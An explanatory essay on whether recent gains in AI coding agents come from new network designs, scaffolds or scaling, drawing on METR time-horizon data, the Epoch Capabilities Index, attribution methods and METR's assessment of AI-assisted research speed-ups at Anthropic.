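# Do recent gains in AI agents come from new architectures or from scaling existing ones?

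## What is an AI agent, and what counts as its architecture?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as searching a folder or running a program, then ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the task is complete. The best-known agents of 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, write and repair software. These agents have improved fast, and researchers disagree about why. Some credit new designs, while others credit more training, data and computation applied to existing designs. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "architecture", which different people apply to different parts of an agent, so we need to describe those parts before we can say which of them improved.

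### One agent, one task

The language model at the centre of an agent only produces a likely continuation of the text it is given, called the prompt. It handles text as tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. In *How coding agents work*, the software developer Simon Willison gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which becomes the six integers 3086, 9059, 10139, 402, 290 and 220. The model carries nothing over from one prompt to the next, so the software around it has to supply the history again with each prompt.

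Suppose a programmer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", an example from Anthropic's developer documentation. The file auth.ts contains code, and the tests are small programs that check whether that code behaves correctly. The request first goes to the scaffold (many engineers say "harness"), the software that feeds the model its context, runs its tools and manages its steps. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Michael Bolin, 2026) describes what OpenAI's scaffold puts before the user's words: general instructions, a list of tools with the arguments each one accepts, rules about which folders the agent may write to, and the name of the current folder. The most basic tool is the shell, which runs commands on the computer.

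In Anthropic's example, the model first outputs a tool call, a short piece of structured text specifying the command `npm test`. A model can only output text, so the scaffold runs the command. Three tests fail. The scaffold appends that result to the prompt and queries the model again, and the model outputs calls to read auth.ts and the test file. On the third pass, it outputs calls to edit auth.ts and then rerun the tests, and all three pass. The fourth output is a one-line report to the user with no tool call, so the loop stops.

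Anthropic counts that as four turns. Bolin would count it as one, since at OpenAI a turn lasts from the user's message to the final reply. Names for the parts cause more confusion than names for the steps. Sebastian Raschka complains in *Components of A Coding Agent* that people treat the model, its reasoning behaviour and the finished product as one thing. The lecture slides in UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals* keep them apart: "Claude Code names the harness; Claude Fable 5 names the model". In the slides' loop, the model chooses the next step, the scaffold checks it against policy and routes it to a tool, and the operating system runs the tests. Raschka lists the checks as whether the tool exists, whether its arguments are valid, whether the user has to approve, and whether the file is inside the project.

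Each pass makes the prompt longer, but the context window limits how many tokens a model can use in one call, input and output together. Bolin points out that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls on a single request and fill the window before it finishes. Scaffolds deal with this by compaction, which replaces older history with a summary. Anthropic warns its users that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost in the process.

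### Inside the model

Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network Google researchers introduced in 2017. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of blocks, also called layers. Each block has two main components, attention and a feedforward module, according to Raschka's September 2026 article on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Attention moves information between tokens. For each position in the text, the network calculates how much weight to give each earlier token and combines their contents accordingly. This lets an error message from the first test run affect an edit the model writes thousands of tokens later. The feedforward module then transforms each position separately. After the last block, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software samples one, and the process repeats.

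What a block computes depends on its parameters (or weights), which are adjustable numbers. Even a small modern model has billions of them. Training sets the parameters in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the network predicts the next token across a huge body of text, and an algorithm called the optimizer adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The result is a base model, which writes fluently but is not yet very good at completing tasks. In a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For a coding task, the grader can simply be the test suite.

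RL of this sort also teaches a model to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. In Raschka's example, a model must find two numbers with a sum of 10 and a product of 21. It tries 5 and 5, finds that the product is 25, then tries 3 and 7 and checks both conditions. Each token in the chain of thought requires another run through the network. Inference compute is the total calculation a trained model does in use. An agent uses it for long chains of thought, extra passes through the loop and sometimes several attempts in parallel.

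### Three things that people call architecture

Machine-learning engineers usually use "architecture" to mean the layout of the network, such as how many layers it has, which form of attention it uses and how often data passes through each layer. In this sense, architecture has changed slowly. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* compared OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, with DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4, from 2024 and 2025, and found them structurally very similar. The differences he lists are a newer way to encode word order, a more efficient grouping of attention computations and a different activation function (the small nonlinear step inside the feedforward module). A possible exception is OpenAI's Astra. Jeremy Kahn reported in September 2026, in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, that it uses recurrent depth, which sends data through some of the same layers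 several times.

Other people mean the training recipe, which covers the optimizer, the schedule that sets how large each parameter adjustment is, and the order and type of training stages. Some use "recipe" more broadly. For an experiment in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author took one published "model recipe" for each year from 2019 to 2025. Their recipes include the network's layout along with the optimizer and the schedule, but treat the text corpus separately. An RL stage is also part of the recipe, and two models with identical layouts can behave very differently if only one of them has been through it.

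"Architecture" can also mean the scaffold, the software around the model. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses "core architecture" for the product's loop, tools and handling of context, and does not discuss network layers. Scaffolds vary widely in size. Willison estimates that a few dozen lines of code on top of an existing model will produce a simple working loop, but says a good one takes much more. The maintainers of SWE-bench, a benchmark of software-repair problems, compare language models inside a deliberately bare loop with command-line access and no special structure. Raschka counts six major components in a full coding scaffold: a survey of the project, reuse of stable prompt text, tools with permissions, trimming of the context, memory of the session, and delegation to subordinate agents.

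Whether Claude Code is a new architecture depends on what "architecture" means, so people who agree on the facts can give opposite answers. If architecture means layout, it is probably not new, because the network is a familiar transformer as far as anyone outside Anthropic can tell. If architecture means recipe, it is partly new, because heavy RL on long coding tasks is recent. If architecture means scaffold, it is new.

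An agent's model and scaffold also affect each other, which makes it harder to tell which one caused an improvement. OpenAI at one point maintained both GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and Raschka cites the pair as evidence that training a model for the scaffold it will run in is worthwhile. When such a product improves, the gain could come from the scaffold, the training, or the fit between them.

### What scaling covers

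"Scaling" is also ambiguous. It originally meant bigger pretraining runs, with more parameters, text and compute. Scaling in that narrow sense would struggle to explain recent gains, because agents kept improving even though GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI cited in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer. The term now also covers more RL, more data and more inference compute. In *RL for LLMs*, a 2026 Stanford lecture, Noam Brown calls reasoning models "a new dimension for scaling" because they use more compute on each question as well as in training. He notes that OpenAI's o1 worked for seconds and o3 for minutes, and that today's scaffolds keep models going for days or weeks.

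Better data is hard to classify as either scaling or something else. If a laboratory filters its text corpus better, it can get a stronger model for the same compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* would count that as software progress, which it defines as needing less training compute for the same capability, whether through better algorithms or better data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, includes data quality in his list of things to scale. Anyone who divides gains between "scaling" and "everything else" has to decide first where the filtering belongs. It is cleaner to count more data as scaling and better data as a separate item.

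Reinforcement learning (RL) is hard to classify as either a new method or the scaling of an existing one. The technique is old, and DeepMind used it in 2016 to beat a champion at Go. Applying it to very large language models, with long chains of thought and automatically checkable tasks, was new, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a quickening of progress to about the time laboratories began doing so. But *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) points out that pretraining first had to produce base models good enough to succeed occasionally. If a model never repairs a failing test, every attempt scores zero and training has nothing to reinforce. Once RL worked, the gains grew with the scale of the training. Brown describes DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early open example from January 2025, as a known RL algorithm "scaled up", with accuracy and answer length rising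 together during training.

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, also appears to combine scaling with a new technique. In Interconnects' *Some ideas for what comes next* (2025), Nathan Lambert accepted the usual account that OpenAI had scaled up the compute for reinforcement learning. He also thought the model's persistence in searching the web, which no other lab had matched two months later, pointed to a technical breakthrough beyond the extra compute.

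### The two accounts, and the ground between them

Dario Amodei gave one of the strongest statements of the scaling account in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He still holds a view he wrote down in 2017 as the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", that only a few things matter much and clever new techniques are not among them. The seven he recalls are raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two related to numerical stability. He says that in reinforcement learning (RL), as in pretraining, performance rises roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of training time, so each doubling of training adds about the same amount. He also sees RL broadening as pretraining did. Pretrained models generalized poorly from narrow text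 and well once the text covered most of the internet, and RL began with mathematics contests, moved on to code and is now spreading to many other tasks.

Patel objected that, unlike pretraining, RL has no publicly known scaling law. Amodei replied by citing what Anthropic sees internally and the mathematics-contest results that other companies have published. This is decent evidence, but much less extensive than the public record for pretraining. His list is also broad enough to include "the RL objective function", so the arrival of RL counts as confirmation of his theory, even though it looks from outside like a new method and is the most obvious counterexample. This makes the theory hard to test.

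Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the belief that scale is enough, argues most forcefully for the importance of new design. When the source code of Claude Code leaked, his article *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* focused on one file of 3,167 lines, much of it a single conditional with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. This was rule-based programming in the style of early AI research, and Marcus took it as proof that Anthropic had combined neural networks with symbolic rules because the networks alone were too erratic. "Claude Code isn't better because of scaling," he wrote. "It's better because it is neurosymbolic." The architecture he means is the scaffold, the conventional code around the model. The leak shows that Anthropic wrote a lot of this code, but finding out how much worse the agent would do without it requires swapping the scaffold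 while holding the model fixed. Raschka makes a milder, more defensible claim that in many practical applications the surrounding system matters as much as the model, which helps explain why a model feels more capable inside Claude Code or Codex than in a chat window.

Many researchers take a middle position, that new methods matter but many of them help only at scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* illustrates this with DeepSeek-V3, from the end of 2024. Its final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, about an eleventh of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and ran on weaker chips. Part of the reduction came from a compressed form of attention and from a "mixture of experts" layout, which activates only a fraction of the network for each token. Epoch found that the most important DeepSeek innovations work best with a lot of compute.

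Lambert's version concerns reliability. A laboratory notices that its agent fails half the time at some mundane subtask, makes new training data for it, and raises the success rate to almost 99%. If a job has ten steps that must all succeed, nine with a 99% success rate and one with 50%, and failures are independent, the agent finishes about 46% of the time. Raising the weak step to 99% increases that to about 90%, with no new network or larger pretraining run. Raschka similarly thinks that better training recipes and data account for most of GPT-6 Astra's performance, and that recurrent depth, if OpenAI used it, may have helped a bit.

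## What would each account predict?

OpenAI could come close to testing Raschka's guess about GPT-6 Astra by training the model again without recurrent depth, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the two versions. Only OpenAI can do this, and few companies would pay for a second training run of that size to answer this question. Everyone else has to rely on indirect evidence, which is easier to judge once we know what each account predicts.

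### What we should see

If a new architecture is responsible for the gains, scores should jump when it is introduced. The new network should also beat an old one trained with the same number of floating-point operations (FLOP), and the gain should disappear when engineers remove the new architecture.

The jump is the easiest of these to observe and the least informative. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) notes that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of logic puzzles and generalization, where its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. But a new model often arrives with new data, more training and a revised reinforcement learning stage, so the jump shows when something changed but not what. Breaks in a trend have the same weakness. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an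 organisation that measures what AI models can do, reports that the error of OpenAI's base models in predicting text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Either a bigger run or a better design could cause a break like that.

If scaling is responsible, capability should rise smoothly with compute, and it should do so in every laboratory that spends the compute. Models built by one recipe at several sizes should also fall on a single line, which Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, set out to check. Their measure of an agent is its time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that it completes half the time. They write the time horizon as Y = F(A × C), where C is training compute and A is a multiplier for the quality of the algorithms. It follows that

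growth rate of Y = γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A)

where γ is roughly the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when compute rises by 1%. If γ is constant, models with the same A should form a straight line on a plot of log time horizon against log compute.

Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 both come in several sizes that share the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level but fitted one slope to all of them. That slope explained 91% of the remaining variation over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The trend flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest with too little data for its size. Correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95%. The evidence is thin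 because it covers only two families and the researchers inferred Qwen's time horizons from other benchmarks.

The accounts are also hard to tell apart because doubling A in their formula has the same effect as doubling C, so we can't tell from a lengthening time horizon alone which one grew. A smooth trend is also weaker evidence for scaling than it looks, because steady, small design improvements would produce one too.

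The scaffold account is easier to test. If it is right, moving a model from one scaffold to another should change its score, and a good new scaffold should improve last year's model as well as this year's. Progress within a fixed scaffold is evidence against it. For instance, when scores rise in SWE-bench's bare loop, the improvement comes from the models or from the amount of work they do on each problem.

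Reinforcement learning fits neither account neatly, but researchers can sometimes isolate its contribution. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss, a base model's average error in predicting the next token, does not depend on the RL stage. If agents improve while pretraining loss stays the same, the gain came from something after pretraining.

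### Why public data rarely settle it

Newer models tend to have more training compute, more data and newer designs all at once. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compare the top-scoring models from the earliest and latest parts of their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute, but it also came from a different company, with different data and more than a year of further research to draw on.

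These factors also influence one another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that researchers developed designs that favour large scale because compute was growing. If compute had been frozen for a long time, they might have found designs that make better use of small runs.

Estimates of algorithmic progress can also be biased because laboratories choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work, for example in small experiments. Whitfill (2025) analyses this problem in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, a statistical fit attributes part of the methods' gains to data and so underestimates progress in methods. If they use less data because they are already ahead, the fit overestimates it. In his simulation, methods improved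 by 45% a year. The estimate fell to 16.5% when the correlation between the quality of a laboratory's methods and the size of its dataset was 0.5, and rose to 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

Whitfill criticized Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a widely used 2024 study. Controlled experiments had found that error falls as dataset size grows, with an exponent of about 0.37, while the study's data gave about 0.04. At face value, this means the study overstated algorithmic progress about ninefold, though Whitfill warns that the two numbers could differ for many other reasons. Anson Ho, who co-wrote the study, conceded in Epoch AI's newsletter that this was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

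Outsiders often don't have the numbers for a better estimate. They need each model's training compute, some measure of its capability and its release date, and laboratories often keep the compute secret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades AI developers on disclosure, recorded a fall in the average score from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data and compute among the most opaque subjects. (Some of the fall may reflect new criteria and newly graded companies.)

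Laboratories also publish few ablations, which are runs with one ingredient removed. Competition is an obvious reason. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that even releasing the company's loss figures took some thought, because they show competitors more clearly where it stands. A good ablation would reveal more, because it would show them which ingredient to copy.

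Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 leaves almost no room to measure further improvement, so researchers have to move to a harder test and start a new series. Estimates of progress also depend on the performance threshold they choose. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) cites work in which the estimated time for compute requirements to halve varied by a factor of ten across thresholds.

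### A worked example

Even with perfect data, dividing a gain between design and scale can be ambiguous. Suppose a laboratory has an old design and a new one, and can train each at a small or a large scale. These scores, out of 100, are invented:

| | Small scale | Large scale |
|---|---|---|
| Old design | 20 | 50 |
| New design | 22 | 70 |

The total gain, from the old design at small scale to the new one at large scale, is 50 points. If the laboratory changes the design first, the score goes from 20 to 22, and scaling up then takes it to 70, so the design gets credit for 2 points and scale for 48. If it scales up first, the score goes from 20 to 50, and the new design adds the last 20, so the design gets credit for 20 points and scale for 30.

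The Shapley method averages each ingredient's contribution over every possible order of adding them. Design gets (2 + 20) / 2 = 11 points and scale gets (48 + 30) / 2 = 39, for a total of 50.

This method hides how much the ingredients depend on each other. Alone, the new design adds 2 points and the larger scale adds 30. The remaining 18 appear only when the laboratory has both, and the method credits 9 to each. Because design is credited with 11 points in total, a reader might expect a small university group to gain 11 by adopting it. Without the larger scale, the group would gain 2. A leading laboratory that dropped the design would lose 20.

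Ablations at full scale need the same care. Removing the new design lowers the score by 20 points, and removing the added scale lowers it by 48. Both numbers are correct, but they can't be read as shares of the gain, because they add up to 68 points and the gain was only 50.

Part of such an interaction could come from the scoring, because a point is harder to gain near the ends of a percentage scale than in the middle. Mertens and colleagues therefore use log-odds, the natural logarithm of y / (1 − y) for a score y. In log-odds, the new design adds 0.12 at small scale and 0.85 at large scale, so the interaction in this example is not just a result of the scoring.

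Researchers have applied the Shapley method to actual AI progress. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* credited gains in image classification about 45% to compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data. The 2024 study that Whitfill criticised credited scaling with 60–95% of the gains in language models. Some cells of the table are empty because few people train an outdated design at the largest current scale, so researchers fill them in using a fitted formula. The choice of formula can then determine the answer. The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) treats a better algorithm as worth the same amount at every level of compute, which rules out any interaction between the two. The appendix considers the alternative, in which better algorithms increase the gain from additional compute.

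Some designs seem to gain more than others from added training compute. Epoch AI cites an experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) in which the transformer's efficiency advantage over an older type of network, the LSTM, grew from 6.3-fold to 26-fold as training compute rose thirtyfold.

### Which evidence deserves more weight

A controlled ablation is the best evidence, because the experimenter decides which model gets which ingredient, which removes the selection problem. The Dwarkesh Podcast experiment is a good public example. Patel and his co-author tested every combination of their seven yearly model recipes and seven text corpora at the same compute. A simple sum of a recipe effect and a corpus effect explained 88% of the variance in scores, so recipe and data hardly interacted, and the share of the gains credited to each would depend little on which was counted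 first.

However, that result concerns recipe and data, and is much weaker evidence about recipe and scale. Each model in the grid used about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly a billionth of the outside estimate for GPT-4.5. Patel and his co-author warn that many gains may be too small to see at that size.

Running one model in several scaffolds is the next best test. The parameters stay identical, and anyone with access to the model can repeat the test. But it only answers the scaffold question, and the answer can mislead. A model that its developer trained for one scaffold, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex, may do badly in another for reasons unrelated to the scaffold's quality. A scaffold that calls the model more often also uses more inference compute, and supporters of the scaling account could fairly attribute that part of the gain to scaling.

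Comparing models that share a base but had different later training separates the effect of pretraining from the effect of everything after it. This comparison is less clean than a scaffold swap because later training usually combines a method, new data and extra compute, so a large difference between two models doesn't show which of the three mattered. Outsiders may also have to guess which products share a base. Published loss figures would help, but Kaplan says that "labs rarely share this kind of data".

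Trends across laboratories are weaker evidence still, but only they can show whether more compute improves results for every developer. Mertens and colleagues analyzed 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, fitting each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. Compute explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier, as the scaling account predicts. Across all 809 models, it explained only 32% of the variation, and some developers of smaller models used compute up to 61 times more efficiently than others.

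The compute figures for large proprietary models are outside estimates, but the pattern held when Mertens and colleagues left those models out. They also excluded reasoning models because they had no data on inference compute, which is a more serious limit for a study of agents.

Insiders' statements rank last as evidence, even though insiders know the most. Pachocki writes that the many methods in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. He and Amodei have presumably seen ablations that no outsider has, but neither has published the runs behind his view, and both work for companies that need to raise money for compute.

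Giving outsiders access solves only part of the problem. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed the evaluators confidential evidence on how much AI was speeding up its research, then redacted most of what they had found most informative. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

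## How fast has agentic capability grown, and when did the trend bend?

Most arguments about the pace of AI agents rest on two measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both have climbed faster since 2024 than before. Anthropic's models began improving faster only in late 2025, about a year after OpenAI's. Researchers disagree about whether this speedup came from AI systems helping with the research or from Anthropic being late to scale up reinforcement learning (RL).

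### Time horizons

To build a time horizon, METR first has to find out how long tasks take people. It collects self-contained problems, mostly in software and machine-learning research, and times skilled humans on them. An AI agent then attempts the same problems, and METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to its successes and failures:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a skilled human time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the chance is 50%. It is measured in human working time, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon may need far less than 12 hours to do the work.

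Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's estimates of its 50% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time, have ranged from just under 12 hours to 14.5 hours. With the lower estimate, METR reports an 80% horizon of only 1 hour 10 minutes. Those two points imply a β of about 0.6, meaning that success falls slowly as tasks get longer. On the same curve, the agent would still complete about 30% of tasks that take a human 48 hours.

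*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published by METR in 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. It seemed to be doubling faster from 2024 onwards, but METR had only six models from that period. In January 2026, METR published a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which added more long tasks and removed some flawed ones. On this suite, the horizon doubled about every four months for models released since 2024 (8-fold growth a year) and every three months for those released in 2025 alone (16-fold). Training compute had been growing three- to fourfold a year, according to Whitfill and colleagues, so the horizon's earlier growth rate was similar to that of compute and its recent rate was higher.

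The size of the bend depends on how one treats the flat year before it. In the revised data, GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3 Opus (early 2024) both have time horizons of about 4 minutes. A line from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 gives a doubling time of about four and a half months, while a line from Claude 3 Opus gives three months. The date of the bend is also uncertain. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR split the models at the start of 2024, but a participant in *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, thought the data would fit a break as late as the middle of that year.

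METR's task suite can no longer measure the strongest models well. Of its 228 tasks, 82 take a human less than four minutes, and Opus 4.6 completes 98% of those. With a logistic curve, the information one attempt gives about the time horizon is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of success. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.02 when p is 98%, so METR learns as much from one task that the agent completes half the time as from about thirteen of the very easy ones. The suite has few tasks long enough to be that hard for Opus 4.6. Between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 three months later, the 50% horizon tripled, while the 80% horizon, which depends more on tasks of around an hour, rose by only about 70%. The two had previously moved together. METR staff accept that the true 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 is beyond what the suite can measure accurately.

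Longer tasks are hard to make. METR spent several researcher-years getting people to complete the existing ones, and that set is still incomplete. Fewer people can do a 16-hour task, and work of that length is rarely self-contained. METR and Epoch AI built a set of long programming tasks called MirrorCode, but models had mastered part of it before the developers finished.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

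The ECI doesn't need human timings. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a sister index made from mathematics questions:

chance that model i answers question j correctly = σ(a × (θ − b))

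σ is the logistic function, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the results together. The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. If a is 1 and b is 0, models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 answer correctly 50%, 73% and 88% of the time. Equal steps in ability produce smaller and smaller steps in score, so the index can follow a model past the point where an easy benchmark stops being useful, as long as harder ones remain. The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

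By Epoch AI's most recent estimate, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. These rates describe two groups of models whose release dates overlap, though people often quote them as the speeds before and after the bend.

In its April 2026 report, Epoch tested eight curves by fitting each to early data and checking how well it predicted later models' results. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on three of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and the mathematics index. Reasoning models had a one-time jump, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that of non-reasoning models. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the evidence for a sharp break is weaker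 than the evidence for acceleration.

The fourth measure, a coding test called WeirdML, did not accelerate. It allows a model only five attempts and no external tools, and Epoch suggests that recent RL has not focused on that setting. The other three measures lean towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and RL is easiest to apply. This pattern fits the view that RL caused the bend, but WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out a break. Epoch also warns that RL, longer reasoning and greater inference compute all arrived within a few months of each other.

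Reasoning models may not explain the whole speed-up, because it seems to have started before them. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the ECI trend bent in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, with growth 90% faster afterwards. For METR's time horizon, the bend came in October 2024, and growth was 40% faster afterwards. The method could account for part of the five-month gap, because a fit that joins two lines has to bend early to reach a sudden jump. But the non-reasoning models in Epoch's newer data sped up as well. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus, the best non-reasoning model almost a year later, scored 126.5. By February 2025, GPT-4.5 had reached 137.6. The average of 6 points a year therefore combines a flat year with one in which non-reasoning models gained 11. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so the flat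 year may be partly noise.

### Inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, concerns a later bend. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They had unusual access, interviewing about fifteen employees and seeing internal data on pretraining, RL, the compute spent on each, and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models themselves (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR took no payment. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

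METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

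With public models alone, one can argue that the pace was unchanged except for a single step up at Claude Mythos, Anthropic's largest class of model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Including the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

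The trend may combine a one-time jump with a steeper slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and found that the data then fitted a slope only 1.63 times the old one. dprkay suspects that Anthropic reached double speed only recently and that 1.5 times is closer for much of 2026, but warns that the error bars are large enough for the pattern to be noise.

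A jump at Mythos would suggest ordinary scaling, since the model is bigger. *Over eight months of progress in two* guesses that Anthropic used around 10²⁷ FLOP to train it. That much compute would be roughly on the industry's long-run trend but could still be above Anthropic's own trend, in which case the gain might be temporary. METR, which saw the real compute figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

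In the previous section's formula, Y = F(A × C), A must have grown faster if compute grew at its usual rate. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI systems that help Anthropic's staff do research, though it calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks non-AI factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much help that would take. (She works at METR but was not part of the project.) If A and C used to contribute equally to growth and C keeps its old pace, A has to grow three times as fast for total growth to double. If A used to contribute two-thirds, it has to grow two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

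Researchers need both labour and compute for experiments to improve A. If the two matter equally, so that research output is proportional to the square root of each, doubling output through labour alone takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the nine to about ten because ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

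That agreement is weaker than it looks because the self-reports are informal and the equal weighting of labour and compute is an assumption. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, so the tenfold gain would have to come mainly from people working much faster with AI help.

Outsiders can't directly check the attribution to AI. Anthropic's redactions from METR's report include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which Anthropic thought could help competitors. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI are also redacted. According to dprkay, one Anthropic researcher's preferred explanation appears in the report only as a redacted non-AI factor, and two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring as a major cause.

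### One speed-up at each company

Later in November 2026, nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer, offered a rival reading in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun in 2024. When the ECI is separated by company, the 2024 bend appears mainly in OpenAI's line. That line became about twice as steep when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and because OpenAI then led the field, the best score across all companies seemed to speed up. Anthropic's line stayed roughly straight until about a year later, when its slope also about doubled, and it has been roughly straight since. If AI-assisted research had added a second acceleration on top of the first, nostalgebraist argues, the best score should now be rising four times as fast as it did originally, but each company's rate has doubled only once. The simplest explanation might be that Anthropic adopted large-scale RL on reasoning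 later than OpenAI.

Epoch's public ECI scores allow a rough check. These rates come from the scores of the first and last model in each row:

| Company | From | To | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini (September 2024) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 15 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (August 2025) | GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 17 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 13 |
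| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 22 |

The rates depend on which models are chosen. If the last row for each company ends with its July 2026 model instead, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's rate falls to 12 and Anthropic's to 18. With either set of models, Anthropic sped up in late 2025 and OpenAI did not clearly do so again, although OpenAI's researchers had coding agents too. This supports nostalgebraist. It also suggests another reason METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included every developer: the rest of the field may already have sped up.

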